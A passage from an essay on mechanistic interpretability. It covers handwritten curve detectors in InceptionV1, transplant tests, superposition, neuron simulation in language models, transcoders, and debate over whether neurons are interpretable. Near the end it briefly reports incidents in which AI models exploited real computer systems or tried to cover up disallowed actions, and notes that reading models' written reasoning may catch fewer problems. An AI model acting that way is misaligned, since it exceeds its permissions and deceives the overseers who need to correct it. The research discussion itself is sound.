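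Of the four claims, these results mostly weaken completeness. Layer 3b contains information about curves that a list of ten neurons misses, and the problem may extend beyond the double-curve neurons. Gorton first studied only the branch of the layer where the known curve detectors are concentrated, then found in a follow-up that even the most concentrated features draw partly on other branches. The results don't affect sufficiency, or sameness for the ten neurons, but they make it less obvious that neurons are the right units for describing the algorithm.

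### What the builder understands

Someone who can write a working curve detector clearly understands a curve detector. Whether they understand *InceptionV1's* curve detector depends on whether the two work the same way, which the copy alone cannot establish. Understanding also comes in degrees. The researchers can explain why a neuron prefers one orientation and why a cup does not excite an arch detector, but they have only tentative explanations for the extra response to perpendicular lines and do not know how to make the neurons less fragile.

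Strict clean-room projects often have one team study the original and write a description, and a second team build from that description alone. Olah did both jobs, so he may have relied on knowledge he didn't write down. If so, the copy shows that he understands something, but not that his explanation conveys it. A better test would be to give the article to a programmer who has never studied InceptionV1 and see whether their network also works.

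### Stronger tests

The most informative next step would probably be a transplant: replace the trained curve detectors in InceptionV1 with the handwritten ones, adjust the scale of their outputs, and see how well the rest of the network works. The later layers would then judge the copy on photographs, by whether its output is usable. The natural measure is how much of the damage from removing the detectors the copy repairs:

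share recovered = (accuracy with copy − accuracy with detectors removed) / (original accuracy − accuracy with detectors removed)

If removal lowered accuracy from 70% to 66% and the copy brought it back to 69%, the copy would have recovered 3/4 of the lost accuracy. However, removal might barely lower accuracy, because other neurons can compensate. In that case it would be better to directly measure the later neurons for circles and spirals. Transplanting one layer at a time would also show whether each handwritten family can replace its trained counterpart.

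Researchers should also test both networks on images that weren't used to build the copy, including photographs without curves. The most useful images are those for which rival accounts predict different responses, just as the Clock and Pizza algorithms behave differently on nearly opposite numbers. Angles, nested arcs and lines with perpendicular "teeth" are good candidates. If the copy shared the trained neurons' odd tendency to respond to perpendicular lines, and nobody had built that in, it would be strong evidence that both networks use the same algorithm, because unrelated algorithms would be unlikely to share such a quirk.

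Any score needs a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing explanations against explicit alternatives, the simplest being a randomised network. For curves, a more demanding alternative would be a handwritten network with a deliberately wrong rule, such as one without inhibition. If that network also approximated the trained neurons, the original match would be much weaker evidence that the neurons are understood.

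Finally, researchers could make the same edit to both networks and see whether they change the same way. If the account of the echoes is right, removing the inhibition from opposing early curves should make the detectors in 3b respond weakly to upside-down curves. If this happened in the copy but not in InceptionV1, something else would be suppressing the echoes there.

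## Can the test be extended to whole networks?

In the talk where he described the handwritten curve detectors, Olah said that no human being understood any non-trivial neural network, and he challenged anyone to "fully understand" just one. He thought success would profoundly change the debate about neural networks, even if it took immense effort. InceptionV1 was the obvious candidate. At the time, his group understood about 3,000 of its 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage of the early layers.

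Olah split the task into two steps, first correctly understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them. The handwritten network tested both steps, but only for hundreds of neurons and about 50,000 parameters. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized language model, has about 32 billion parameters, 640,000 times as many, and the largest models have trillions. One person working through 50,000 parameters a month, which is probably faster than the curve work went, would need more than 53,000 years to do the same for Qwen3-32B.

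### Why handwriting stalled

A program can fill in the weights, so most of the work is finding rules for it to follow. This was unusually easy for curves because of their rotational symmetry. Deeper layers have less symmetry to exploit. For example, Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads over three layers. The pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons combine them to respond to a head facing either way. A programmer could write one pathway and mirror it, which would save about half the work, but could not produce a car detector by rotating a dog detector.

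Polysemantic neurons are a harder obstacle. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the link amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider individually. The tangent rule specifies what the weights between two curve detectors should be, but no comparable rule exists for a neuron that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs.

Olah and colleagues also used one circuit to propose why such neurons exist. In layer 4c, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. In the next layer, the car feature passes to a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than to another pure car detector. The researchers called this superposition. They thought it let the network store a feature without dedicating a neuron to it, and recover the feature later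 as long as cars and dogs do not appear together.

The idea relies on a fact of geometry. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. As a made-up example, suppose a network has just two numbers in which to store three features, and gives each feature a direction 120 degrees from the others:

dog = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

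If several features are present, the network adds their pairs together. To read out a feature, a later neuron uses that feature's direction as its weights and replaces a negative total with zero.

| Present in the image | Stored pair | Dog readout | Car readout | Boat readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
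| Dog, car and boat | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly for one feature at a time, works less well with two and fails with three. ReLU neurons cannot output negative numbers, so a real layer would need a different arrangement, but the same trade-off would apply.

Someone writing a network by hand could give every feature its own neuron. The copy would then contain neurons with no counterpart in the trained network, so a neuron-by-neuron comparison like the one for curves would be impossible. In superposition, features also share a neuron only because they rarely interfere, so the groupings are arbitrary and understanding one neuron would help little with the next.

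### Rebuilding a neuron from a sentence

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps, which are decomposing a network, describing its parts and validating the descriptions. The curve researchers did all three themselves. In 2023 Steven Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 for the last two steps. They showed it passages of text and how strongly a neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, fired at each word, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. Given only that explanation, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activity word by word. The score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activity, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no better than chance.

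Like the handwritten circuit, this method turns an explanation into a working imitation and compares it with the original neuron. But it imitates only the neuron's output. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so an imitation that always fires half as strongly as the neuron still scores 1.

Even so, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure, according to Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay also reports that when Anthropic studied a small one-layer language model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Results like these helped shift the field's focus from neurons towards sparse autoencoders.

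Recent results are much better. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), a team at the startup Goodfire that includes Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of its many groups of neurons. The neurons work slightly differently from those in InceptionV1:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

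Here x is the input, g and u are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The result can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and researchers call these two sides the neuron's poles.

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways. A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy because few random passages mention Colorado, for example, so a vague description of a Colorado neuron, such as "western American states", might do nearly as well. A model also wrote new texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is more impressive, and resembles feature visualisation.

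The remaining test comes closest to transplanting a handwritten neuron. The researchers silenced a neuron, put simulated activity in its place, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The simulation repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. For example, if silencing a neuron caused 10 units of damage and the best possible repair undid 8 of them, a typical simulation would undo about 5.8.

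This result covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues justify the restriction by showing that the weak ones contribute little. When they silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations on each pass, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by inneratom-ai (2026), questions how far this generalises, since the 7.8% figure comes from a single model and leaves out an "expert" group that is always switched on. With that group included, the same rule keeps about 18% of active neurons. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same 2.9%. The number of neurons is more relevant than the share to anyone hoping to rebuild a model. In the Gemma 3 family, that number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000 as the models grew, even though the share fell from 37.9%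 to 21.5%.

When no person writes the weights, the test loses accuracy and also stops requiring anyone to specify how a neuron works. Someone who handwrites a curve detector has to specify *how* to find a curve, but the description "mentions of Colorado" specifies only *what* to find. A second language model, which nobody understands in detail either, then has to find it. Tigges and colleagues partly make up for this by tracing which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. But they don't build a working neuron from that information, so their scores test the description and not the account of the wiring.

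### Replacing parts of a model with something more readable

Another approach rebuilds the wiring but lets training set the weights. Researchers replace part of a network with a trained substitute designed to have only a few features active at once, then test how well the whole network still works.

Early substitutes did badly. In 2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders into a language model at a single layer usually made the model only about as good as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Bushnaq complained that most papers hid this by reporting changes in loss on a linear scale, even though a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. By the same reasoning, the 2.9% rise in Goodfire's test may be worse than it sounds.

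In 2025 Anthropic introduced circuit tracing, which replaces all of a model's MLP blocks, the layers that contain its neurons, with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of the transcoder's features reads the model's activity at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and later ones. With this replacement, the model chose the same next token as the original about half the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers copied the attention patterns from the original and added corrections for the transcoder's errors. The resulting "local replacement model" matches the original exactly on that prompt, but only because it includes those corrections, which nobody has explained.

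The exact match therefore proves little, and edits to the original model give better evidence. For example, when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the tracing showed that features for Texas led to the answer "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". So the model did use the state as an intermediate step, at least for that prompt.

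A replacement model resembles the handwritten network more closely than a simulated neuron does, because it has readable weights and connections that run from input to output. But researchers still have to work out what a transcoder's features mean, whereas people understood the handwritten weights before they built the network. Training also optimises the transcoder to give similar outputs to the original model with few active features, so it might compute those outputs in a different way. The replacement model shows how information flows between tokens, but it doesn't explain why attention moves information to those tokens.

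### Was superposition the wrong explanation?

Replacement models make most sense if a network's own neurons are too tangled to understand. Cammarata used to think they were, but now argues that the field misread the evidence. He and Olah showed only one circuit of this kind, the car-and-dog circuit, and he never saw another. If the car feature were being stored, some later neuron would have to read it back out, like the readouts in the table. Cammarata reports that nothing reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right shape. He now thinks the car-and-dog circuit shows ordinary generalisation.

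Cammarata blames InceptionV1's uninterpretable later layers on problems with its architecture, and says weak tools made those problems look worse. The group had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. He retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, without changing its size or training data, and judged 99–100% of last-layer neurons easily interpretable. He calls the result "the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand", which is close to the answer Olah was looking for in 2020.

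Cammarata trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks make up for a shortage of neurons through superposition, individual neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things. Instead, they responded to broader categories. One neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. This seems to me the best evidence in the essay, because the two explanations predict different results. It doesn't rule out superposition in other networks.

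For neurons that still respond to several things, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect related things as well during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might well have called the neuron polysemantic.

This approach risks explaining too much, since a determined observer can find a link between almost any two things. Olah and colleagues had found nothing in common between the cats and cars that excite one neuron. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now contends that the neuron responds to a V shape found in both. Drawings could help settle this, as they did for curves. If Cammarata is right, plain V shapes should excite the neuron, and cat faces and car fronts with the V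 removed should not.

Cammarata preliminarily estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that the figures depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations are included. For example, a Titanic neuron also activates weakly on stories about voyages more generally. Tigges and colleagues are on the same side of the debate, but they accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

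Other researchers have found support for parts of this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

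Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also doubts that neurons use superposition, partly because the interference would cause too much noise. But Linsefors expects something like it in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. If so, neurons without superposition are connected through a stream that has something like it, so a person could know what two neurons do and still find the connection between them hard to write.

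### Does a readable neuron count as a rebuilt one?

Cammarata's percentages mostly concern the first of Olah's two steps. A neuron can be easy to label long before anyone can explain its weights. The 2020 study of 3b:379 gave good evidence that the neuron detects curves, but building a copy required knowing how it does so, which *Curve Circuits* later explained.

Small errors also matter more in a whole network than in a single neuron. If each copied layer preserved 95% of what the next layer needed, about 77% would be left after five layers and less than 5% after 60. Real networks may correct some errors or amplify others, so this is only a rough guide. Still, a score for one simulated neuron in an otherwise intact model is only weak evidence of what would happen if every neuron were simulated.

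The retrained InceptionV1 would suit an intermediate test. Researchers could keep its early layers as they are, set the weights of one later layer by hand from the neurons' labels (for example, windows above wheels make a car), and measure the network's accuracy. If the labels accurately describe what the neurons do, the network should keep working. If it fails, that would show that the labels leave out something important, even if 99% of them looked right to a person.

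*Media Monitor* reports that the critics named in MIT Technology Review's coverage object on different grounds. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. The first objection is weaker since Goodfire published its November study. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. His figure can be compatible with Cammarata's 90% if understanding a model means being able to explain its computations and not just label its neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update on the big picture. Cammarata concedes that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons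 matter. Gorton's curve features suggest that such combinations matter to some extent even in an early layer of InceptionV1.

### Why two leading teams changed course

Nanda's team had already moved away from Olah's goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. The team measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave examples of simple methods of steering a model that did better than complicated ones.

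Earlier that year, Nanda had told Rob Wiblin in an interview that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", because models are too messy for anyone to understand enough of them to give robust guarantees. Identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time could still be useful alongside other safety methods. A handwritten copy has to meet a higher standard, since the missing 10% may include something the circuit needs to work.

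Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to decompose models fully into interpretable parts and explain how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text looks more tractable. Urgency is also much of the reason for the shift. Newer models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its models exploited real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions.

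This shift began before Cammarata's essay appeared, so it is not a judgment on whether neurons are clean, but it means that one of the groups best placed to attempt a whole-network rebuild now has other priorities. The text-based tools the group favours could reveal what a model is processing during an incident, but like a neuron's written description, they do not supply the weights needed to rebuild the computation.
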